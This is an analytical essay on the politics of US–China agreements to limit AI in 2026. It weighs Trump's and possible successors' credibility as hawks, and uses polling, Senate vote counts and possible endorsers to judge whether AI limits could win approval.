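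Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's readout also promised closer cooperation on AI. The American government had not yet released its own account when The Straits Times published *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

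That week, Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as quoted by Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. The two positions are compatible if Trump rejects international bodies but would accept a deal between Washington and Beijing, though he hasn't said this explicitly.

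Trump announced at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He did not describe the guardrails or give a date for negotiating them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called the announcement a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American companies and help China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific account on the business channel CNBC the same day. He called the understanding on military AI one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he described it in three ways:

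- Humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes.
- AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.
- Nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a very wide range of decisions, down to one drone's choice of a single target. The third might allow a commander to approve an operation and then leave AI systems to select every target. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a human would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has answered this question or explained how it would monitor compliance.

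The understanding was also not in any written statement issued after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese readout's line about human control covers AI in general and mentions no restrictions on military systems. Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, but a future American president would have no written commitment to hold Xi to.

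| Date | President | Announcement on AI | How firmly recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden | Government talks on AI | Announced by both governments |
| May 2024 | Biden | Officials meet in Geneva | No joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | In both governments' summaries |
| May 2026 | Trump | A new intergovernmental dialogue | Announced by both governments |
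| September 2026 | Trump | Incident channel, and a further dialogue by November | In both governments' statements |
| November 2026 | Trump | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | American officials' remarks only |

Biden's Lima statement is narrower than Bessent's understanding but considerably firmer. None of the six entries is an AI limit.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The main unfinished business is trade, including tariff cuts and the future of a truce that expires on 10 January. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes for an international pact on AI safety a year later, according to Enikos' early-December report *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which drew on Politico's reporting. He will probably avoid any substantial move at the summit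 itself. Washington's resistance to international regulation is one of his obstacles.

### Does Trump count as a hawk?

Trump was a hawk on China by the fairest evidence, his record before the current rapprochement began with a trade truce in October 2025. In his first term he appointed officials who made American policy towards China much more confrontational. He began his second by raising tariffs so sharply that Chinese exports to the United States fell by nearly 20 percent in 2025, according to Fair Observer's *The Illusion of the Grand Bargain* (2026).

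Since then Trump has taken softer positions on chip exports and Taiwan. His administration delayed a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, which he had called a "very good negotiating chip". After evidence emerged that Iran had used Chinese satellite images to target strikes, including one that killed three American soldiers, he played it down and said the United States and China spied on each other. Hindustan Times concluded that he had disavowed his first-term legacy.

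Trump has also been unusually warm towards Xi in public. In September he greeted Xi at the airport, the first time in 64 years that a sitting American president had done so for a foreign leader arriving in Washington. Xi returned the gesture in Shenzhen, where Trump called him a friend and said there would never be a problem while they were both in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

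In November, however, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

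But the rule is weak evidence about Trump's own beliefs, because his administration contains hawks and he sometimes lets them act. The Treasury and State departments helped draft it, and Bessent had complained publicly that Commerce was too slow to restrict chip sales. Trump reportedly put off tougher measures, telling reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." He has also suggested that Nvidia could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist.

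Trump's earlier hawkishness also differed from Reagan's. Much of Trump's quarrel with China was about trade, and tariff cuts and soybean purchases could satisfy that complaint. Reagan had long distrusted Moscow's intentions, so other sceptics could treat his signature on an arms treaty as some evidence that the treaty was safe. Trump's signature on an AI agreement would be weaker evidence, since sceptics might suspect him of trading safety for a better commercial deal.

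Trump is easier to classify on AI itself. He wants the United States to win, boasts of its lead and dislikes regulation. If he accepted a binding limit on AI, he would be going against his known views, even if nobody still thought of him as tough on Xi. Business leaders and Republicans who share his dislike of regulation might then believe that the danger was real.

Trump is probably best described as a former China hawk who has become conciliatory towards Beijing but remains competitive about AI. Chinese officials seem to have noticed the difference between him and the people around him. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing sees the president as a check on harder-line voices in Washington, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero called Trump "Xi's best option". Clare would expect an adversary to regard a dove this way when hawks are waiting to replace him. So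 far, though, Xi has offered hospitality, two pandas for a zoo in Atlanta and promises of coal purchases, but no concession on AI that would be hard to reverse.

Biden wasn't clearly a dove either. His administration kept and extended the tougher China policy of Trump's first term, and the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) records him emphasising that the two countries were in competition. On China policy as a whole, the Biden of 2024 was arguably more hawkish than the Trump of 2026. The difference in party between the two presidents therefore can't be treated as a difference between a dove and a hawk.

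### How Washington received the talks

Republican hawks have been more visible inside the administration than among opponents of its AI diplomacy. Bessent, whom KJZZ describes as more hawkish on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, became the main advocate for the Shenzhen understanding. He told viewers that keeping humans in military decisions had nothing to do with the race for better AI, and that America must still win that race.

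Bessent's role partly resembles an endorser's, since a known sceptic was vouching for the agreement just after the government had tightened chip controls. In Kreps and colleagues' model, new controls could even serve as a side payment to hawks. But Bessent works for the president, so his approval is less informative than an independent senator's, and there is no evidence that anyone traded the controls for his support.

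The bluntest scepticism before the September summit came from an unnamed former Trump official, who told Politico, "There isn’t a deal to be had on AI" (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*). The official doubted that such a deal would ever be realistic, but was not attacking Trump for seeking one.

No well-known Republican hawk in Congress appears to have led a revolt against the September or November announcements, whereas twelve conservatives abandoned Nixon over China in 1971. Today's hawks may have stayed quiet because they trusted Trump, which would fit the saying. But party loyalty could explain their silence equally well, and so could the fact that Trump had made no concessions on AI, which would leave even a suspicious hawk with little to attack.

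Several Democrats complained that Trump was asking Xi for too little. On 23 September Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators urged him to negotiate a formal agreement on developing, testing and using the most advanced AI models. In their letter, which appears in the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they called for technology to verify that both sides were complying. Their proposal was much closer to AI limits than anything either president has attempted.

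Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, went further after Shenzhen, calling on Congress to pause the development of advanced AI and ban artificial superintelligence. In June Senator Mark Kelly, also an Arizona Democrat, had introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the American military adopts AI. Congress has not passed them. Bills like these could define Bessent's phrase "a human being involved" for American forces, whatever China did.

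Democrats are still not doves on China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects them to press for stricter controls on AI chips once they take over Congress in January. A Democrat can consistently want both a verified agreement on dangerous systems and fewer chips for Chinese laboratories, but Beijing might see the chip controls as a reason to refuse the agreement.

Foreign policy specialists disagreed about whether the meetings achieved much. Ryan Hass, who worked on China in Obama's White House, noted that the leaders spent only 30 minutes on substantive talks in the Oval Office in September and concluded that the purpose was pageantry. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, thought the working groups and crisis channels might make relations more durable. Before the summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a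 sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that cooperation on the worst dangers might be possible.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council welcomed the idea behind the Shenzhen understanding. He told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He also warned that nobody has worked out concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or escalates a war. Negotiators would need such scenarios to decide what a ban should cover.

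### Is Trump a Nixon figure?

Roger Stone, a longtime Trump ally who worked for Nixon's campaign as a young man, praises the May visit as a return to Nixon's practice of engaging an adversary from strength (Stone 2026, *President Trump Channels Richard Nixon, Not Bill Clinton, in Leverage with China*). He contrasts it with Clinton's support for China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which he blames for enriching a rival.

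Jon Czin, a former CIA analyst now at the Brookings Institution, saw almost the reverse. He said on ChinaTalk that Trump's emphasis on trade and market access could have come from the Clinton or George W. Bush administration. Trump had brought the heads of Apple, Tesla and Nvidia to Beijing, and Czin suspected this made the Americans look as if they had come to do business rather than compete.

In a less flattering comparison, the same discussion likens Trump's hope of running the world with Xi to Nixon's failed détente with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. It argues that strategic competition prevents real cooperation however well two leaders get on. The historian Sergey Radchenko recalled the care Nixon took over his handshake with Zhou Enlai in 1972, and thought Trump's open admiration of his hosts was "over the top".

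These comparisons are about China policy in general. On AI, The Cipher Brief makes the most optimistic case, using Reagan and Gorbachev as its model. It argues that Trump and Xi could strike an accord because they understand power in similar ways and will negotiate seriously only with an equal. That might explain how the two leaders could agree, but not whether Americans would believe Trump when he told them the accord was safe, which is the point of the saying.

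Another weakness of the analogy with 1972 is that Nixon and Mao had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. AI could become a similar common threat if accidents or attacks made both governments fear it more than they fear each other. Bessent's remarks suggest this hasn't happened yet, because his answer to dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead of them.

### What the comparison can show

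Xi has been willing to discuss AI with both Biden and Trump, and he made his most precise commitment so far, to human control of nuclear weapons, to Biden. That counts against the idea that Beijing will deal only with a Republican, but it doesn't show that Democrats get better terms. Trump could not be the first to obtain the nuclear commitment, because Xi had made it before Trump returned to office, and a broader promise about military AI is harder to give.

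Trump negotiated after Biden, so he could draw on the experience of Geneva and Lima. The AI systems under discussion were also far more capable by then, and he was settling a trade dispute with Xi at the same time. Any of these differences could have affected the results as much as his hawkish reputation did.

Neither presidency provides evidence about the last term in the product, the chance that the country approves. Biden and Trump made declarations and opened channels that needed no vote in Congress and did not require the United States to dismantle anything. The saying would be tested hardest if a president asked Congress to accept a burdensome restriction on American AI in return for one on China's, and neither president has done so.

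Biden and Trump didn't reach a binding agreement with Xi mainly because neither seriously tried to. Biden sought talks and a statement of principle, and Trump has said he won't slow down. A binding version of the Lima statement would be a modest first attempt, since both governments have already endorsed the principle. But they would have to agree on how to inspect the most secret parts of their nuclear command systems, and senators who let the declaration pass without comment might object to a binding version.

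## What a Republican or a Democratic president would face in selling AI limits

A president who asked Congress to restrict American AI in return for Chinese restrictions would face a public that has warmed to China. In July 2026 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, found that 57 percent of Americans wanted the United States to "undertake friendly cooperation and engagement with China", while 40 percent preferred actively limiting the growth of China's power (Kafura, *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, 2026).

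Democrats of every kind favoured cooperation with China, while Republicans were divided. Supporters of Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, who make up 61 percent of Republicans, preferred limiting China's power by 63 percent to 36. Among other Republicans, 57 percent wanted cooperation. The share of all Republicans who wanted cooperation rose from 33 percent in 2025 to 43 percent, according to a Korean report on the survey, 최 (2026), *'중국 10년전보다 더 존중받아', 미국인 57% 대중관계개선 필요*.

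People can want to cooperate with China without liking the country. In Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026), only 34 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans viewed China favourably.

### Polls on restraining AI

Republicans and Democrats agree more about AI than about China. In a late September AP-NORC poll, most adults said AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of likely voters taken the same month, found that large majorities in both parties put safety ahead of innovation. The University of Maryland asked about a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a human choosing the target.

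| Poll | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kafura; 최 | Cooperate with China rather than limit its power | 57% | 64% (moderate or conservative), 72% (liberal) | 43% |
| Labow | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| *Trump and AI* | Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 76% | 80% | 73% |
| University of Maryland | Ban lethal autonomous weapons by treaty, with an agency to enforce it | 74% | 77% | 75% |

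The Maryland result deserves the most weight here because respondents first considered arguments on both sides, including the argument that a ban could give an advantage to enemies who use such weapons. Support has slipped from 81 percent in 2024, but it withstood an objection that opponents of any AI treaty would certainly raise.

Few polls ask about an agreement with China. The closest is a September YouGov poll for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, and ReThink Media, a communications group. 余's *民意反差* reports that 85 percent of registered voters would rather manage AI's risks responsibly and work with China to reduce them than advance AI as fast as possible. About three-quarters of Republicans supported cooperation. But the question pairs "responsibly" with cooperation and mentions no drawbacks, so almost anyone could agree with it.

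Support for AI limits falls when a question mentions losing the lead. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63 percent said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Other pollsters found more willingness to accept that risk. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and in Stagwell's *September Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), two-thirds put safe use above competition with China.

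All three questions concern American restraint while China remains free to continue. A limit on both countries should be easier to defend if people believe China would comply. The polls may therefore understate support for a verified agreement, though they were also taken before anyone had campaigned against one.

Many voters also disagree with their president about who is ahead in the race, and may be mistaken. Trump says the United States leads by at least a year. In June, only 17 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats told Pew Research Center (2026) that their country was ahead, and more people in each party thought China was. Voters who think China leads might welcome a limit that holds it back, or might fear that the limit would make its lead permanent.

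### Does a dove still pay a penalty?

A dove's credibility gap should matter less when a majority already favours cooperation, as it did in 1971. Democrats also no longer seem to have a general reputation for weakness abroad. In NPR's *Poll* (2026), 42 percent of voters in September thought Democrats would handle foreign policy better, while 36 percent thought Republicans would. That lead reflects opinion of Trump and his war with Iran as much as opinion of Democrats, and it could change quickly under a Democratic president.

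Technology is also where the public is most suspicious of China. NPR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran* (2026) reports that in May, 62 percent of Americans opposed significantly reducing trade with China, but seven in ten wanted to stop American companies from selling it sensitive high-tech products. Voters who want cheaper imports can still distrust any promise China makes about AI.

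Some of the support for cooperation with China may depend on who is president. Republican support rose by ten points in the year when Trump agreed to a truce with Xi and flew to Beijing. If those Republicans were following Trump, a Democratic president could not count on them. 최 notes that the Chicago Council could not tell whether Americans in general had changed their minds about China or were reacting against Trump's policies. If they were reacting against his policies, some of the support might disappear when he leaves office.

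A Democratic president would also need votes from Republican senators, who have to win primaries. MAGA supporters are a majority of Republicans and mostly want to contain China. A dovish president could therefore avoid punishment from voters as a whole and still fail in the Senate.

### Tough on China, keen on AI

To support AI limits, the public would have to believe both that unrestricted AI is dangerous enough to justify giving something up and that China would comply. A president known for toughness on China is more believable about compliance, and toughness towards the rival was the only reputation that mattered in selling nuclear arms treaties. A president known for opposing AI regulation is more believable about the danger, since that president would not ask for limits lightly.

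This is an inference from the models of acting against type, and nobody appears to have tested it. To illustrate how the two reputations might combine, with invented numbers, suppose people give a claim a 0.85 probability of being true when the president making it acts against type and 0.60 otherwise. Suppose also that the two claims are independent, and that people support an agreement if they see at least a 50 percent chance that both are true.

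| President's reputation | AI is dangerous enough | China will comply | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough on China, keen on fast AI | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Tough on China, wary of AI | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Conciliatory to China, keen on fast AI | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Conciliatory to China, wary of AI | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Either reputation is just enough to sell the limits, and a president with neither fails. In practice the two claims are probably not independent. A president who fears that AI could kill everyone might accept flimsy assurances from Beijing, so being wary of AI could make the president less credible on whether Beijing would comply.

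The polls suggest the public needs little persuading about the danger. About eight in ten adults say it is very or extremely important that the government keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). If people put the danger at 0.85 whoever is speaking, a conciliatory president who is wary of AI also reaches 0.51, and only toughness on China would raise that figure. A change of heart by a president who had been enthusiastic about AI would matter more to people who still think regulation is the bigger threat, such as investors and many Republicans in Congress.

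Voters would have to notice that the president had changed position. In *Trump and AI*, 42 percent of Republican likely voters thought Trump put innovation first, 28 percent thought he put safety first, and 30 percent weren't sure. More than half of them, therefore, might not see a request for limits as a reversal.

The parties have no settled reputations on AI either. Labow found that 23 percent trusted Democrats more on the subject, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. Voters would therefore learn little about why a president wanted limits from the president's party alone.

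Restraint is popular, so a politician might adopt it to win votes. That would help a limit pass, but an AI enthusiast who converted for that reason would give nobody new evidence that AI is dangerous. Trump has other possible motives, and sceptics would ask whether he backed a limit for safety, to help sell chips or for his own benefit. He wants a Nobel Peace Prize, and he and his commerce secretary face a backlash over their relationship with the former head of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as KJZZ reports. James Chen, a political scientist at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win" after the midterm elections.

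### Trump until January 2029

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The next day, Democrats and allied independents had 54 Senate seats and Republicans had 44, with Alaska and Mississippi uncalled, according to The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). Even if every Democrat and allied independent voted for a treaty, it would need 11 to 13 Republican votes.

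Winning Senate approval for a treaty limiting AI looks easy for Trump. At least 88 percent of Republican senators voted for each arms treaty that a Republican president signed, and the same share now would be about 40 votes. To reach 67, he would need about 27 Democrats, or half of them. Conservatives who disliked the treaty would have no better leader to turn to, as Haig said of Nixon's critics. MAGA supporters are the Americans most opposed to cooperation with China, but they are also the most loyal to Trump, who would be proposing it.

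It is harder to say whether Democrats would help. Their support for arms treaties has never fallen below 83 percent, but the last such treaty a Republican president submitted was SORT, more than 20 years ago. *Trump and AI* reports that 95 percent of Democrats disapproved of the president. A Democratic senator who helped give him a historic success would have to explain it to those voters while House Democrats were investigating his administration and his family's business interests.

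But Democrats would find it awkward to reject something they had requested. Cantwell and 16 colleagues had already urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on advanced AI, and most Democratic voters want slower development. Democrats would most likely ask for more, such as stronger inspections, rules for American companies at home and tighter controls on chips. Trump hinted at how that bargaining might go when he told an interviewer before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" and then "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR.

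Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the midterms had reduced Trump's room to deliver what he had promised. This seems right for tariff cuts and chip sales, which Democrats can obstruct. But the midterms may have given him more room on AI limits, because the new majority wants them more than the old one did.

Trump also can't run again, so voters have little means of punishing him. In Goldfien's theory, a leader whom voters can't remove needs motivation more than credibility, and Trump has mostly lacked motivation. That may be changing. He explained the joint guardrails he announced after Shenzhen by saying that "super intelligence" might be "too super", according to KJZZ. Technical outages had by then led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and a few more failures might increase his motivation. He is the president with the best chance of getting limits approved,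 but he hasn't said whether the guardrails would bind either country.

### A Republican successor

Vice President J.D. Vance is the most obvious Republican candidate for 2028. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he told other governments that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Three months later, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the United States should pause if AI became dangerous. Vance replied that he didn't know, because China might not do the same.

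That answer leaves more room for limits than the Paris speech did. Vance's stated worry is that China would carry on alone, which inspections could in principle address. If he asked for limits as president, he would be going against what people expect of him on AI, and arguably on China too. On the invented numbers above, that would put him in the most believable position.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio, another possible candidate, has a longer record on China than either Vance or Trump. Beijing sanctioned him in 2020, when he was a senator, for criticizing its human rights record. His signature on an agreement would reassure people worried about Chinese cheating. But nobody can tell from his speeches whether he would be a moderate or an extreme hawk, in Schultz's terms, once one was on offer.

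Neither man could rely on the personal loyalty that protects Trump. A new president has to face voters again, and a rival could attack an agreement with Xi in the next primary, as Ashbrook attacked Nixon's opening to China and Reagan attacked Ford's détente. A successor might therefore have to make concessions to Republican hawks for an agreement that Trump could simply announce. He would also face pressure in favour of limits. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. In the midterms, voters in both parties turned against the unchecked building of data centres. A Republican could present limits as restraint on technology companies and hardly mention cooperation with China.

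### A Democratic successor

The likely Democratic candidates have said more about regulating AI than about limiting it jointly with China. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed a law in September 2025 that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A year earlier he had vetoed a stricter bill, which gives him some claim to moderation. He also met Xi in Beijing in October 2023, which opponents would certainly bring up. Pete Buttigieg, the former transport secretary, argued in a 2025 essay that the country was still underreacting to AI.

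Senator Mark Kelly, whose bills on military AI would preserve human judgement, might be better placed than either to sell AI limits. He flew combat missions as a Navy pilot and serves on the Armed Services Committee. Voters who defer to military experience might believe him if he said an agreement was safe.

None of the three is known for a detailed proposal on AI limits with China, so anyone classifying them as hawks or doves would have to rely on their positions on other subjects.

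Any Democratic president would need more outside help than a Republican. On present numbers, a treaty would need the votes of at least 11 Republican senators, about a quarter of them, although the 2028 elections will change that. In 2010, 13 Republican senators voted for New START, a third of the Republicans who voted. Of those 13, only Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski were still in the Senate before the midterms, and Collins has just lost her seat in Maine.

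Obama avoided this problem with Iran by not submitting the agreement as a treaty. That would be harder with AI. Obama had to lift sanctions, which the law let him do. A president who promised to cap the size of training runs would have to restrain private American companies, which would probably take an act of Congress. Opponents could then fight the limits in the courts, in the House, and in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. A Republican would face the same obstacles but would have less reason to avoid a treaty.

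### Who could vouch for an agreement, and at what price

Endorsers in the Senate would have to know something about both AI and China. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced one bill in 2025 to cut American AI off from China and another to make developers submit advanced systems for government testing. He is a hawk who already thinks the technology is dangerous, so colleagues would mainly take his approval as a sign that the inspections were sound. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed making chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Todd Young, also an Indiana Republican, helped lead the Senate's bipartisan work on AI in 2023 and 2024. Young would be easier to win over than Hawley or Banks, so doubtful Republicans would learn less from his support.

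Any of them might ask for tighter chip controls in return. That would be a real concession for Trump, who would like to sell China older chips. A Democrat who already wanted such controls would give up nothing by agreeing, as Nixon gave up nothing by backing the Trident submarine.

But using chip controls as side payments could make China less willing to sign. Moscow put up with American spending on submarines and warheads because it could build its own. Chip controls hurt China directly and restrict the technology under negotiation. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that a bill before Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would probably be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing. Offering such controls to win the last few Senate votes would raise the chance of approval at home but lower the chance of acceptance abroad, and could lose China's agreement altogether.

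Defence spending on AI has a different flaw, which is that it would undo part of the limit if the money went to the kinds of system the agreement restricted. Kennedy's bargain over the test ban suggests a better concession, since one of his four safeguards was a stronger ability to detect Soviet tests. A president today could offer money for monitoring Chinese data centres, protecting American laboratories from theft and defending networks against attack. Hawks want all of these anyway, and the monitoring would make the agreement safer. If an endorser insisted on more autonomous weapons instead, that would tend to weaken the agreement.

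### Laboratory heads, scientists and generals

Like legislators, the heads of AI companies know more than voters do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside laboratories, coordination within the industry and cooperation between governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace needed managing. Their calls for restraint ought to be believable, because they profit from building AI and so seem to be acting against their own interests.

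Leading AI companies could also benefit from limits. Rules that slowed everyone down could preserve their lead, and an agreement that bound Chinese laboratories would restrain some of their competitors. Amodei has also argued for years for strict controls on chip exports to China. That record helps him with hawks, but a company with Chinese rivals would want those controls anyway. Senators could learn more from a laboratory head who supported a specific limit that would cost the company money, such as a cap below the size of its next planned training run, than from general calls for a slower pace.

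Scientists have less money at stake, but many of the best known have taken sides. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, have warned about AI for years, so their approval of a limit would surprise nobody. By Calvert's reasoning, support from a prominent sceptic such as Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed fears that AI will escape human control, would be more persuasive. Scientists could also help judge whether inspectors would notice a forbidden training run, which politicians can't judge on their own, but they know much less about whether the Chinese government intends to cheat.

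Retired commanders and intelligence officials would carry more weight on that. Jost and Kertzer's finding about military advisers suggests that their support would help any president, and a dove most of all. In one precedent, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined Hinton, Bengio and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon in October 2025 in signing a public call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Signing a statement is easier than defending inspections before a Senate committee, but it shows that concern about AI can unite people with very different politics.

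### Sign now or wait?

In Goldfien's theory, the best partner for an elected hawk is a dove whom voters can't remove. Voters can't remove Xi, and on AI he at least talks like a dove. He has repeatedly told Trump that the two countries should keep the technology under human control, and his government has promoted international AI governance since 2023.

Xi's wider record suggests otherwise. China has stepped up its military activity around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, according to Hindustan Times. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks with the United States over weapons sales to Taiwan, and a dispute over the island could end talks on AI in the same way. Xi has so far offered only words, whereas Gorbachev offered deeper cuts than his predecessors and accepted inspectors.

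The words also fit China's interests. If the United States is ahead, a limit that stopped it and let China catch up would suit Beijing, whatever Xi thinks about the danger. A limit that froze both countries where they stand would preserve the American lead, and he might well refuse it. A cap set above what either country has built would give neither side an immediate advantage, so his response to it would reveal more about his beliefs.

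Beijing seems to want to settle what it can with Trump. Hindustan Times reports that in September it sought to extend the trade truce until the end of his term but got only two months. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that "the window to really preserve this detente is closing", because he expects the relationship to become more competitive once the new Congress meets. An agreement with Trump would also bring Republican votes that a Democrat might never get.

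But the truce gives China time, which may be what it wants most. Rush Doshi, who oversaw China policy in the Biden administration, thinks Beijing intends to use the next few years to consolidate its rise. If Chinese officials think their laboratories will catch up, they can expect better terms later. They may also doubt that anyone in Washington can speak for the government. Guo told CNA that the split in Trump's cabinet over chips left Beijing unsure whom to talk to. She thought talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

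Waiting for a Democratic president would also have drawbacks for Beijing. A Democrat would probably be keener on limits, but also on inspections and chip controls, and would have a harder time getting an agreement through the Senate. Beijing would have to concede more for an agreement that was less likely to pass. But Republicans tend to abandon arms agreements, which makes a deal with Trump less dependable than his Senate majority would suggest. Xi also has a slowing economy and a Communist Party congress to prepare for in 2027. He has little reason to hurry into a binding agreement unless he fears AI itself, and he could show that fear by offering to let inspectors into a Chinese data centre.
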